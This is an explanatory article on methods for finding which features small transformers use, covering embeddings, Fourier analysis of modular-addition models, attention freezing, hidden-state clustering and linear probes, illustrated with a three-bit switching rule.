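# Finding which features a small transformer uses: embeddings, probes and attention maps, tested on classification tasks with switching rules

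## What it means for a small transformer to use a feature

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into a prediction, layer by layer. Large language models are transformers with dozens of layers; GPT-3 has 96. A small transformer has one layer or a few. Researchers train it from scratch on a single narrow task, and training takes so little compute that they can repeat it many times. In a classification task, the model must assign each sequence one label from a fixed set.

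A feature is a property of the input on which the correct label may depend, such as the value of one token or the number of times a token occurs. Researchers often write the labelling rule for a classification task themselves, so they can measure how often a model's labels agree with it. But two models can agree with the rule equally often while using different features, and either may rely on features its designers didn't consider. To find out which features a model uses, researchers examine its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction) or change them and see how this affects the prediction.

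### From tokens to class scores

A transformer takes in symbols called tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The model has a learned vector for each token, called the token's embedding, so a sequence of tokens becomes a sequence of vectors, one per position. Attention, the step that combines information from different positions, does not by itself account for their order. Many models therefore add a position vector to each embedding, and others build position into the attention computation.

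Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far, and each layer reads from it and writes to it through linear maps. What a layer adds stays there until another layer removes it, so the stream can contain information that no later layer reads.

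A layer usually has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads that work side by side, and each head moves information between positions. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lightly simplified, the weight with which position *i* draws on position *j* is

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

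Here the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$ are linear functions of the vectors at the two positions, $d_h$ is the number of dimensions in the head, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The table of these weights is the attention map. The head then adds $\sum_j a_{ij} x_j W_{OV}$ to position *i*, where $x_j$ is the vector at position *j* and $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix. Separate sets of weights therefore determine where the information comes from and what the head moves.

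The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), handles each position separately. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back to the stream.

A classifier takes its prediction from the final vector at one position, the readout position. In models where each position can use only itself and earlier positions, this is normally the last one, since no other has access to the whole input. Multiplying the final vector by an output matrix gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the model's answer. Because the final vector is a sum, each score is too. Ferrando and colleagues show that each head and each MLP at the readout position adds its own term to the scores, as does the embedding there. A token elsewhere in the sequence can therefore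 affect the answer only if attention heads carry information from it to the readout position, directly or in stages.

### Why researchers write the rule themselves

Elhage and colleagues began with models of at most two layers, without MLPs, because modern language models were too complex to reverse-engineer directly. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), a study of a two-layer transformer trained on a parity rule, also defends minimal models and synthetic data because they rule out contaminated training sets, memorisation and corpora that nobody can inspect. Researchers who choose the rule themselves can also check a method's results. If the method indicates that a model ignores a certain token, they can work out what accuracy such a model could reach and compare that with the model's actual accuracy.

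The drawback of studying small transformers is that they differ from the systems people care about. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) presents evidence that transformers trained on single synthetic tasks often implement short, readable programs, at least when they also handle inputs longer than those in training. It leaves open whether language models do anything similar. Small models also have limited capacity, which restricts the features they can contain. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), five-layer models trained on children's stories had neurons for surface syntax and simple narrative conventions, but according to the paper, models of that size cannot represent abstract reasoning. Results on small transformers are best read as tests of the methods in a setting where a wrong conclusion might be caught.

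### Depended on, encoded, used

The example throughout is a small rule on three independent fair bits, *s*, *a* and *b*. The label equals *a* if *s* = 0, and *b* if *s* = 1. Engineers call this function a multiplexer. *Aging, computation, and the evolution of neural regeneration processes* (2019) uses it as a task for toy neural networks and likewise describes it as a selector bit that determines which of two other bits becomes the output.

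A one-layer transformer can compute the label exactly if each bit has its own pair of tokens and the sequence ends with a readout token. A head that attends evenly to the whole sequence copies all three bits to the readout position, each along its own direction. Two ReLU neurons, which pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero, then compute the label. ReLU(*a* − *s*) equals 1 only when *s* = 0 and *a* = 1, ReLU(*b* + *s* − 1) equals 1 only when *s* = 1 and *b* = 1, and their sum is the label. A two-layer model can compute the same labels differently. Its first layer copies *s* to the readout position, and the second layer's query, which now depends on *s*, makes the head attend to either *a* or *b*.

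A researcher can ask whether the labelling rule depends on an input feature, whether the model encodes it, and whether the model uses it. Dependence is a property of the task, and the researcher can determine it from the rule. A model encodes a feature if someone could recover the feature's value from the model's activations, typically with a probe, a simple classifier trained on those activations to predict that value. A model uses a feature if its representation of the feature's value affects its prediction on some inputs.

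All three can come apart, and small changes to the example are enough to show it:

- Suppose the even-handed head brings *s*, *a* and *b* to the readout position but the MLP reads only *a*, so that the model always answers *a*. The rule depends on *s* and the model encodes *s*, without using it.
- Suppose instead that the head puts all its weight on *a*. The rule still depends on *s*, but the readout position no longer encodes it. (The embedding at the position of *s* still does, trivially, so a claim that a model encodes something needs a place attached.)
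- Add a fourth bit *c*, a coin toss with no bearing on the label. The even-handed head will carry it along with the others, and the model then encodes a feature on which the rule does not depend.
- Let *c* equal the label in every training example. A model that copies *c* is right on all of them, and it uses a feature that the rule never mentions.

A probe can detect information that a network doesn't need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained recurrent networks to say whether two strings begin with the same letter. They inserted an extra letter, *c*, into a random half of the strings, where it was irrelevant to the task. A probe could still tell from the trained network's activations, considerably above chance, whether a string contained a *c*. When they shrank the network, task accuracy held steady while the probe's accuracy fell,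 which suggests that a model with little spare capacity carries less unused information. It is unclear how far this result applies to small transformers, since a residual stream passes along whatever enters it unless some layer removes it.

Later work found the same gap in other architectures. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested language models on counting how often a letter occurs in a word. Probes recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy at most layers, and the correct count was still recoverable at earlier layers even when the model answered incorrectly. Probe accuracy fell at the final token, from which the model makes its prediction, so the models encoded the count but failed to carry it there.

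*The Objective Decides* (2026) examines a network that predicts the next state of a physical system. A linear probe recovered the system's energy almost perfectly, but overwriting the encoded energy with another plausible value changed the prediction no more than an equal change along a random direction did. After a change to the training objective alone, the same direction in the same representation began to affect the output, a difference the probe would not have detected.

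A probe may also fail to find a feature that the model uses, even though the feature must be present somewhere between input and output to have any effect. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts objects in simple images, and swapped activations between images with different counts. In the middle layers, swapping the activation at a single object could move the predicted count towards that of the other image, although a linear probe recovered little about the count from such positions. In the final layers, the probe was over 90% accurate at the object positions, but swapping their activations had no effect. The count had evidently reached the readout position by then, and the model no longer used the copies at the object positions. A model can therefore use a feature in one place and ignore a decodable copy of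 it in another. Huang and Chang note that the middle-layer swaps often failed to restore the full count when the image had more objects, so those positions carried at best a rough version of it.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the same distinction between information that a system merely represents and information that it uses in its computation. They advise selectively removing or altering the information and checking whether later states, or the output, change as expected. This is the right standard for any claim about use, but it is hard to meet because one has to know which inputs to test, and with a switching rule the choice of inputs determines the result.

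### What averages hide

In the three-bit example, a model that always answers *a* ignores two of the bits the rule depends on, *s* and *b*. It is still right every time when *s* = 0. When *s* = 1, the label is *b*, which matches *a* half the time by chance. The model's overall accuracy is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 75%.

Several other models do as well or better:

| The model answers 1 when | Bits it uses | Accuracy | Where *s* = 0 | Where *s* = 1 |
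|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1 | *a* | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 | *a*, *b* | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| *a* = 1, and either *b* = 1 or *s* = 0 | *s*, *a*, *b* | 87.5% | 100% | 75% |
| the label is 1 | *s*, *a*, *b* | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The overall figure does not distinguish the top two models, but splitting it by *s* does. The model with 87.5% uses the switch but still does not follow the rule, so showing that a model uses every relevant feature does not show that it combines them correctly.

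The same trouble affects the scores that people compute to rank features by relevance. A natural one is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The label is a fair bit, so there is exactly one bit of uncertainty to remove. Someone who knows *a* can predict the label with probability ¾, and the remaining uncertainty is

$$H(\tfrac{3}{4}) = -\tfrac{3}{4}\log_2\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2\tfrac{1}{4} \approx 0.81$$

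So *a* alone carries about 0.19 bits about the label, and by symmetry so does *b*. The switch *s* alone carries none, because both labels are equally likely whichever value it takes. Ranking features by this score would therefore put *s* level with a random bit unrelated to the task. But every model needs *s* to solve the task, because *a* and *b* together determine the label only when they agree. Without *s*, the best possible accuracy is again 75%. Once *a* and *b* are known, *s* supplies the remaining half bit of information about the label.

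Another measure is how often flipping a bit changes the label. Flipping *a* changes the label when *s* = 0, flipping *b* changes it when *s* = 1, and flipping *s* changes it when *a* and *b* differ. Each condition holds for half of all inputs, so the three bits get the same score. The score for *s* is no longer zero, but it doesn't show that *s* plays a different part from *a* and *b*. Averaging the signed change in the label, with a move from 0 to 1 counted as positive and the reverse as negative, again gives zero for the effect of raising *s* from 0 to 1.

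The roles of *a* and *b* become clear when they are measured separately for each value of *s*. When *s* = 0, *a* carries the full bit of information about the label, and flipping it always changes the label, while *b* carries none and flipping it never does. When *s* = 1, the roles are reversed. The difference between the two cases shows the relevance of *s*. *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (2013) calls two variables contextually independent when they are independent for a particular value of a third variable, even if they are dependent for other values. Here, the label is independent of *b* when *s* = 0 but not when *s* = 1, so whether *b* matters depends on the value of *s*.

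The rule uses *b* only when *s* = 1, so a test of whether a model uses *b* will find almost no effect if most of its inputs have *s* = 0, even if the model follows the rule perfectly. It is just as easy to conclude wrongly that a model follows the rule, because a model that always answers *a* passes every test on inputs with *s* = 0.

### Kinds of switching rule

The three-bit rule is the smallest of a family of switching rules, in which one part of the input, the switch feature, decides which other features determine the label, or which function of them does. *New Evolutionary Computation Models and their Applications to Machine Learning* (2021) defines the general multiplexer as having *k* address bits that select one of 2^*k* data bits. As *k* grows, each data bit predicts the label less well. With two address bits, a model that copies one fixed data bit is right 62.5% of the time, and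 with three, about 56%. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) introduced multitask sparse parity, in which a control bit selects a subset of the remaining bits and the label is the parity of that subset (whether it contains an odd number of ones). If the subset has two or more fair bits, no single bit carries any information about the label, even on the correct side of the switch. Finding the features then requires both sorting the inputs by branch and either examining bits jointly or flipping them.

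In all these rules, one token or a small group of tokens indicates which branch applies, though the learner still has to discover which tokens those are. In latent rules, no token indicates the branch, and the model has to infer it from the rest of the sequence. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a three-layer transformer was given five worked additions and then had to solve a sixth. In half of the training sequences the sums were ordinary, and in the other half every answer was too large by one. Only the worked examples showed which convention applied. After training, the model scored around 50% on each kind, about what one would expect from a model that can add but cannot determine which convention applies. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses a similar design with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that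 update by a fixed local rule. The model has to work out which rule is active from several successive states.

Evidence of a named switch can appear in a single token's embedding, before any layer runs. A latent switch is a relation among several tokens, so no single token's embedding can encode it, and the model has to compute it before any evidence can appear.

Rules also differ in how long a branch stays in force. The switch holds for the whole input in the multiplexer, but for only one step in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026), where the token right after a "+" must be the most recent even number and any token may follow elsewhere. The model's error rate at the constrained positions stayed near chance for roughly the first 7,500 training steps, while its general loss was already falling. During that time it learned the overall token frequencies and how to tell "+" from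 other tokens. Because the model could recognise the switch before it followed the rule, this is another reason not to assume that a model uses a switch just because it encodes it.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, compared two kinds of switching rule. Their sequences consist of numbers modulo 127, and each new number is a weighted sum of the two before it, with the weights given by a rule from a fixed pool. In the latent version, a single unnamed rule governs the whole sequence. In the tagged version, a tag before each new number names the rule for that step, and the rule can change every time. The first two numbers carry no information about the latent rule, so the researchers count predictions only from the fourth number on, compared with the third in the tagged version. A two-layer model learned a mixture of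 ten tagged rules but only two latent ones. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra work of identifying the rule. That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the cause, because the versions differ both in whether a token names the rule and in whether the rule can change midway.

A rule can also be latent and change within a sequence without notice. The model then has to infer the current rule and detect when it has changed. Researchers still need to measure on each side of the switch. If the switch holds for the whole input, they sort test sequences by branch; if it changes within the sequence, they sort positions. When the rule is latent, they need to get the branch labels from the program that generated the data, because nothing on the surface of the sequence marks the branch.

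## What the learned embeddings show

The embeddings are the easiest part of a small transformer to inspect. A token's embedding is the same in every input, and a researcher can read it from the trained weights without running the model. Every path from a token to the prediction starts at its embedding, so embeddings can be used to rule out some claims about which features a model uses. They are not enough on their own to show that it uses a particular feature.

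### From the embedding matrix to the class scores

The embedding matrix $W_E$ has one row per token, and row $e_t$ is the embedding of token *t*. Researchers usually begin by comparing rows, either by their distance $\lVert e_t-e_u\rVert$ or by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(e_t,e_u)=\frac{e_t\cdot e_u}{\lVert e_t\rVert\,\lVert e_u\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Training starts from random vectors, so the baseline is the similarity of two random vectors. In *d* dimensions this averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.09 for 128 dimensions. If two tokens end up with a similarity of 0.9, training must have brought them together. A similarity near zero may only mean that bringing them together would not have reduced the loss.

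Principal component analysis (PCA) gives a view of all the tokens at once. It subtracts the average embedding $\bar e$ from every row and finds the direction $v_1$ along which the rows vary most, then the direction $v_2$ perpendicular to $v_1$ along which they vary most, and so on. These directions are the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

$$C=\frac{1}{V}\sum_t (e_t-\bar e)^{\top}(e_t-\bar e)$$

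where *V* is the number of tokens. Plotting $(e_t-\bar e)\cdot v_1$ against $(e_t-\bar e)\cdot v_2$ puts each token on a flat map.

Neither distances nor principal components take account of what the rest of the model does with the vectors. For that, one has to follow the embeddings forward. Suppose that token *t* stands at position *j*, and that head *h* at the readout position gives *j* the attention weight $a^h_j$. Through this head, the token adds the following amount to the score of class *c*:

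$$a^h_j\,(e_t+p_j)\,W^h_{OV}\,u_c$$

Here $p_j$ is the position vector and $u_c$ is the column of the output matrix for class *c*. Elhage and colleagues call the head's part of this path its OV circuit. The product $e_tW^h_{OV}u_c$ depends only on the weights, so a researcher can tabulate it for every token and class. The path is exactly linear if the attention weights are fixed and the model has no normalisation step. Many small models leave that step out.

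In a model with an MLP, the same formula gives a token's contribution to a neuron's input, with the neuron's input weights in place of $u_c$. After the nonlinear function, however, the contributions of different tokens are no longer additive. The one-layer model for the three-bit rule, in which *s* decides whether the label is *a* or *b*, has two neurons that receive *a* − *s* and *b* + *s* − 1. The bits have no direct path to the class scores, so a table of direct contributions would be blank. In the table for the neurons, *a* raises the first input, *b* raises the second, and *s* switches between them by lowering the first and raising the second.

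### What equal and unequal embeddings prove

Suppose two tokens have identical embeddings, $e_t=e_u$. The model receives token *t* at position *j* only as the vector $e_t+p_j$, so replacing *t* with *u* changes no activation or class score. This holds for every input, including kinds absent from training, and the proof needs no test data. If each bit of the three-bit rule has its own pair of tokens and the two tokens for *b* have the same embedding, then *b* has no effect on the model's output on either side of the switch.

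Trained embeddings are rarely identical, and near-equality proves less than exact equality would. A small difference between two embeddings changes the scores by at most *L* times the length of that difference, where *L* is the most the scores can change per unit of change in the input. Later layers can make *L* large, so even a small difference could change the scores substantially.

The converse is false, because a model can treat tokens *t* and *u* identically even when their embeddings differ. Let $\delta=e_t-e_u$. In a one-layer model, a position other than the readout position affects the prediction only through its keys and values, which attention computes by multiplying the position's vector by the learned matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. If $\delta W^h_K=0$ and $\delta W^h_V=0$ for every head $h$, swapping *t* for *u* at such a position changes neither the attention weights nor the heads'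 outputs at the readout position, however large $\delta$ is. Even if a head carries the difference to the readout position, the MLP and the output matrix may be insensitive to it. Embeddings also differ by default, because they start as different random vectors and training need not bring them together.

The choice of vocabulary also limits what embeddings can show. If all three bits use the same two tokens, 0 and 1, and only their positions mark them as *s*, *a* or *b*, then all three share a single difference $e_1-e_0$, and we can't tell from it which bit the model uses.

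### Circles in modular addition

The best-studied embeddings come from models trained on modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder of *a* + *b* after division by a fixed number *p*. The rule never switches in this task, but work on it shows how much researchers could learn from the shape of the embeddings and where they drew the wrong conclusions from it.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers on tables of operations like this one. Each number had its own token, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7. Some models fitted the training examples early but began to answer unseen ones correctly only much later, which the researchers called grokking. To see what such a model had learned, they applied t-SNE, which arranges points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close, to the rows of the output matrix. These rows are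 the vectors for the answers, not the input embeddings. In a model trained on addition modulo 97, the rows formed a ring, and a line joining each number to the one 8 larger ran around it. Placing each number *t* at 12*t*/97 of a full turn would produce this order, because adding 8 would then move a number 96/97 of a turn, just 1/97 short of a whole circle.

Structure of this kind was clear in only some of the networks, and Power and colleagues offered the plots as a source of intuition. They also trained models on a switching rule, in which the answer was *x*/*y* if *y* was odd and *x* − *y* otherwise (both modulo 97), and found that the models could generalise. Their published plots cover modular addition and the composition of permutations. The switching rule would have been a harder case, because subtraction and division arrange the same numbers in different orders.

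Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, replaced the visual impression with a measurement. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 and took the Fourier transform of the embedding matrix, which measures how much of the embeddings varies as a wave around the numbers. The strength of frequency *k* is

$$F_k=\sqrt{\Big\lVert\sum_t \cos(w_kt)\,e_t\Big\rVert^2+\Big\lVert\sum_t \sin(w_kt)\,e_t\Big\rVert^2},\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

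The trained embeddings had appreciable strength at only six of the 56 distinct frequencies, while random vectors would spread over all of them. Each of the six frequencies places the numbers on a circle in its own plane, so a plot of two principal components can leave out most of the structure.

The model then combined the sines and cosines of *a* and *b* into those of *a* + *b*, and gave each candidate answer *c* a score close to a weighted sum of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies. Every term in that sum peaks where *c* is the correct answer. With five frequencies, the formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores. Removing any one of the five from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. The sixth frequency was visible in the embedding matrix, but the later parts of the model did not use it significantly, so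 the embeddings alone would have suggested one feature too many.

The most useful Fourier measure can depend on the operation a model is learning. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposed two measures of Fourier structure for tracking training progress. Measuring how few frequencies dominate worked well for addition, but measuring whether the components leaned towards sines or cosines worked better for multiplication. A researcher who looked only for a few strong frequencies could miss structure in a model trained on an operation other than addition.

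### One circle, two algorithms

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, including one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights. Both learned circular embeddings, $E_t=(\cos wt,\ \sin wt)$, but they added in different ways, so a circle in the embeddings does not determine how a model adds.

The model with ordinary attention used what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, the one that Nanda and colleagues had described. It adds the angles of *a* and *b*, as one adds hours on a clock face. This requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do. The model with constant attention used the Pizza algorithm. It takes the midpoint of the two embeddings:

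$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\!\Big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big)\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the model can find the answer from the slice of the disc in which the midpoint falls. For that it needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons can supply, and no multiplication. The resulting scores are

$$\text{Clock: }\cos(w(a+b-c))\qquad \text{Pizza: }\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

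The extra factor shrinks the Pizza's scores when *a* and *b* lie on opposite sides of the circle, since their midpoint is then close to the centre. Zhong and colleagues tested for this by measuring how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same *a* − *b*, relative to its variation over all pairs. They also compared how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings, because these responses should match in the Pizza but generally not in the Clock.

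| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| How circular the embeddings are | about 99.8% | about 99.8% |
| Similarity of the responses to *a* and *b* | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Relative variation in score at a fixed *a* − *b* | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Algorithm | Pizza | Clock |

The measure taken from the embeddings gives the same result for both models, and the measures that distinguish them come from the scores. The researchers also kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention model and deleted the rest of the embedding. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

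That model's embeddings contained six circles. Three accounted for most of its accuracy, and the other three, which Zhong and colleagues call accompanying pizzas, were best suited to correcting errors on opposite pairs. The accompanying circles alone gave only 16.7% accuracy, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that these circles played no significant role in the final predictions. It is uncertain how small their role was, because the paper reports the accuracy of the three main circles as 91.4% in one place and 99.7% in another, against 100% for all six.

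Most of the models that Zhong and colleagues trained did not meet their criterion for circular embeddings. Of the one-layer models, 34% met it, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The criterion was strict, so some of the remaining models may have had nearly circular embeddings, but others had embeddings along a line or a three-dimensional curve.

Later work looks for what these solutions have in common and how they arise. Small changes to the training settings had produced different circuits, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract description to cover them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies a two-layer network without attention and attributes its Fourier features to a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which the random starting weights favour some frequencies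 over others. Neither result lets a researcher infer a particular model's algorithm from a circle in its embeddings.

### A transformer with a hidden labelling function

In February 2023, Stephen Casper published a one-layer transformer that sorted pairs of numbers into two classes, and challenged others to find the program that had generated the labels. Unlike the researchers in the modular addition studies, the solvers did not know the rule in advance. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* credits the solution to Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn.

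Each input consisted of two numbers from 0 to 112 and a constant third token, which served as the readout position. The model labelled 98.6% of the 12,769 possible pairs correctly. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn saw no obvious pattern in the attention weights, so they froze each head's weights at their averages over all inputs. The model still labelled 92.7% of the pairs correctly.

With attention frozen, everything up to the MLP is linear. The vector at the readout position becomes a constant plus one vector for the first number, *A*, and one for the second, *B*:

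$$x=\text{const}+\sum_h m_{h,A}\,e_A W^h_{OV}+\sum_h m_{h,B}\,e_B W^h_{OV}$$

Here $m_{h,A}$ and $m_{h,B}$ are head *h*'s average attention weights on the two positions. The solvers called *x* an extended embedding. When they applied PCA to it and coloured the points by the model's answer, the two classes were already largely separate before the MLP had done anything. Two directions, α and β, accounted for most of the separation. Along each of them, every number makes one fixed contribution as *A* and another as *B*, and the model answers 1 when both totals exceed a threshold:

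$$f_\alpha(A)+g_\alpha(B)>\theta_\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad f_\beta(A)+g_\beta(B)>\theta_\beta$$

The MLP computes the "and". The solvers thus reduced the model to four lists of numbers and two thresholds. This summary agreed with the frozen model on 97.9% of pairs and with the original on 91.5%.

To check the account, they replaced the values that should be irrelevant under it with values from other inputs. Replacing the values along the other 126 directions of the vector left 97.1% of the labels unchanged, or 99.3% if they also kept a third direction fixed. They then replaced the values along α and β with values from the same side of the threshold. If one value was below its threshold, the other could take any value, since the answer should be 0 regardless. With all these replacements at once, 94.1% of the labels stayed the same. They also pushed the extended embeddings in random directions,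 and their boundaries predicted the new labels for small pushes but not for large ones.

These checks support the description of how the model gets from the extended embedding to its answer. The role of attention is less certain. Freezing the attention lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. The solvers suspected that variation in attention only perturbed the embeddings slightly, and that the full model had learned to compensate. The frozen model's errors lay close to the thresholds, where small perturbations would matter, which fits this explanation, but the solvers didn't regard it as conclusive.

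The solvers never found the labelling program. They thought the weights contained no such program, because the model had memorised the shapes of the two regions and interpolated between training examples. The four lists are a compressed picture of those regions. Casper notes in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that the challenge was therefore solved with some reservations, since the solvers explained the mechanism but did not recover the program. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, a later analysis of the same model, describes the process rather differently.

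The solution depended on attention having little effect. In the two-layer model for the three-bit rule, however, attention goes to *a* or *b* depending on *s*. If the head's attention were frozen at its average, the head would deliver an even mixture of *a* and *b*, and accuracy would fall to 75%. A table of extended embeddings for that model would not capture the switch.

### Hidden states in models that learn several tasks

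When a model has to infer its task from several tokens, no single embedding can show which task the model chose, so researchers apply the same tools to hidden states, the vectors at later layers.

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on many functions of the form *z* = *ax* + *by* modulo 29. Each sequence consisted of worked examples of one function, and no token identified the rule, as in the latent version of Chen and colleagues' recurrence task. The researchers kept the earlier examples fixed, ran a two-layer model on all 841 possible values of the last pair (*x*, *y*), and applied PCA to the output of individual heads.

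One head in the first layer produced a circle made of smaller circles. The pattern became visible when the researchers labelled each number by its exponent as a power of 27. Modulo 29, the powers of 27 run through every number except zero, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding their exponents. The arrangement was the same for every function. A head in the second layer produced a similar figure, but its arrangement changed with *a* and *b*. From this, He and colleagues infer that the head has information about the specific task. In models that had trained on fewer functions and could not handle new ones, the figures lost their shape.

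The inference is sound if "information about the task" means only that the output varies with the task, but it doesn't show that the head represents *a* and *b*. The researchers say the second-layer head in effect copies earlier examples, and the answers in those examples change whenever the function does. The two-layer model also appears not to need the coefficients. It looks for an earlier pair that is a multiple of the new one and scales that pair's answer to match. For example, if (2, 3) gave 5, then (4, 6) must give 10, whatever *a* and *b* are.

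*Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering* (Wu and Varshney, 2025) used an explicit switch between tasks. Each sequence began with an instruction, a string of symbols that identified one of 50 tasks, followed by a single input token. Each task had 152 instructions on average and consisted of five arbitrary input-output pairs. Many tasks shared the same inputs, so the model needed the instruction to choose the right output.

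Wu and Varshney grouped the hidden states of a six-layer transformer at the input token, the readout position, using K-means, an algorithm that divides points into a given number of clusters by distance. The clusters matched the tasks increasingly well as training went on, and better in higher layers than in lower ones. For the input embeddings, the match hardly changed during training. To rule out clustering by wording, the researchers changed one word in some instructions and assigned the altered versions to a different task. The original and altered instructions mostly fell into separate clusters. The training examples nearest to an unseen input also came increasingly from the same task as that input.

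Wu and Varshney made a good match between clusters and tasks more likely by giving K-means the true number of tasks and by applying t-SNE first where it improved the clustering. The nearest-neighbour result does not depend on either choice and is better evidence that states from the same task lie close together. The paper also reports strong clustering in several older open language models, but the labels there were only three broad categories of task, such as translation.

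Wu and Varshney suggest that the clusters help the model to solve the tasks. With 50 tasks, five pairings each and 25 possible symbols, an input belongs to about ten tasks on average, and no two tasks pair it with the same output. A model that ignored the instruction would therefore be right about one time in ten. The trained model did far better, so it must use something in the instruction that distinguishes the tasks. The evidence that it uses the clusters is that clustering and accuracy rose together during training, with a correlation coefficient above 0.6 in the higher layers, but two measures that both improve with training will correlate even if neither depends on the other.

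K-means groups states by the features that spread them furthest apart, which may not be the features that later layers use. Suppose that in the three-bit example the head copies *s* to the readout position ten times as strongly as *a* and *b*. The states then form two tight clusters, one for each value of *s*, even if the MLP uses only *a* and the model always outputs *a*. If the head instead copies *s* a tenth as strongly as *a* and *b*, the clusters follow *a* and *b*, but an MLP with large weights on *s* can still compute the rule exactly.

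Two further experiments by Wu and Varshney come closer to testing whether the model uses the task information in its hidden states. Models that first learned to predict the task from the instruction later learned the tasks themselves faster and more accurately. Wu and Varshney also trained a small additional network to recognise certain tasks from the final hidden states and switch to a different output layer for them. It worked well, which shows that another network can use the information in those states. They did not run the experiment that would show whether the original model uses this information, which is to keep the input token fixed, move its hidden state from one task's cluster to another's, and check whether the answer changes to the one the other task requires.

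## Probing the model's activations

Clustering and PCA pick out whatever makes activations differ most, which may not be the feature a researcher wants to know about. In probing, the researcher chooses a feature first, trains a probe to predict it from the activations while the model stays fixed, and uses the probe's accuracy to measure how well the activations encode it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of information present in network activations. It adds that researchers still need to consider carefully what such findings imply.

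### How to fit a probe

1. Choose a layer and a position. In a classifier, the readout position is a natural place to begin.
2. Run the trained model on many inputs. For each one, store the activation vector *x* at the chosen place together with the feature's value *z*. Researchers who generate their own inputs can make *z* independent of the other features, so that the probe cannot predict it from something correlated with it.
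3. Split these pairs into a training set and a test set that share no inputs. This can be difficult in small tasks. The three-bit rule has only eight possible inputs, so the two sets will overlap unless the sequences also contain irrelevant tokens that vary.
4. Fit a linear classifier to the training set. For a feature with two values, this is usually logistic regression, which chooses a vector *w* and a number *c* so that the formula below gives high probability to the correct values. Most researchers also add a penalty on large weights.
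5. Measure the accuracy on the test set and compare it with several baselines.

$$P(z=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+c)}}$$

The simplest baseline for a probe's accuracy is the accuracy of always guessing the more common value. Training another probe on the raw input shows how much of that accuracy is possible without the model. Training one on the activations of an untrained copy of the model shows how much is due to the architecture and the random starting weights.

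Probe accuracy can be surprisingly high even on an untrained network, because random layers can scramble their input without destroying the information in it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used images of large letters made up of small copies of another letter. A linear probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained vision network could identify either letter with more than 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, recovered the value of a single input bit from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

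### Probing the three-bit rule

In the one-layer model for the three-bit rule (*a* if *s* = 0, *b* if *s* = 1), the head copies all three bits to the readout position. Before the MLP, the vector there is a constant plus a separate direction for each bit, so linear probes recover *s*, *a* and *b* perfectly. Because the head only copies bits from the input, the probes would be just as accurate under any labelling rule, so their accuracy is not evidence that the model follows this one.

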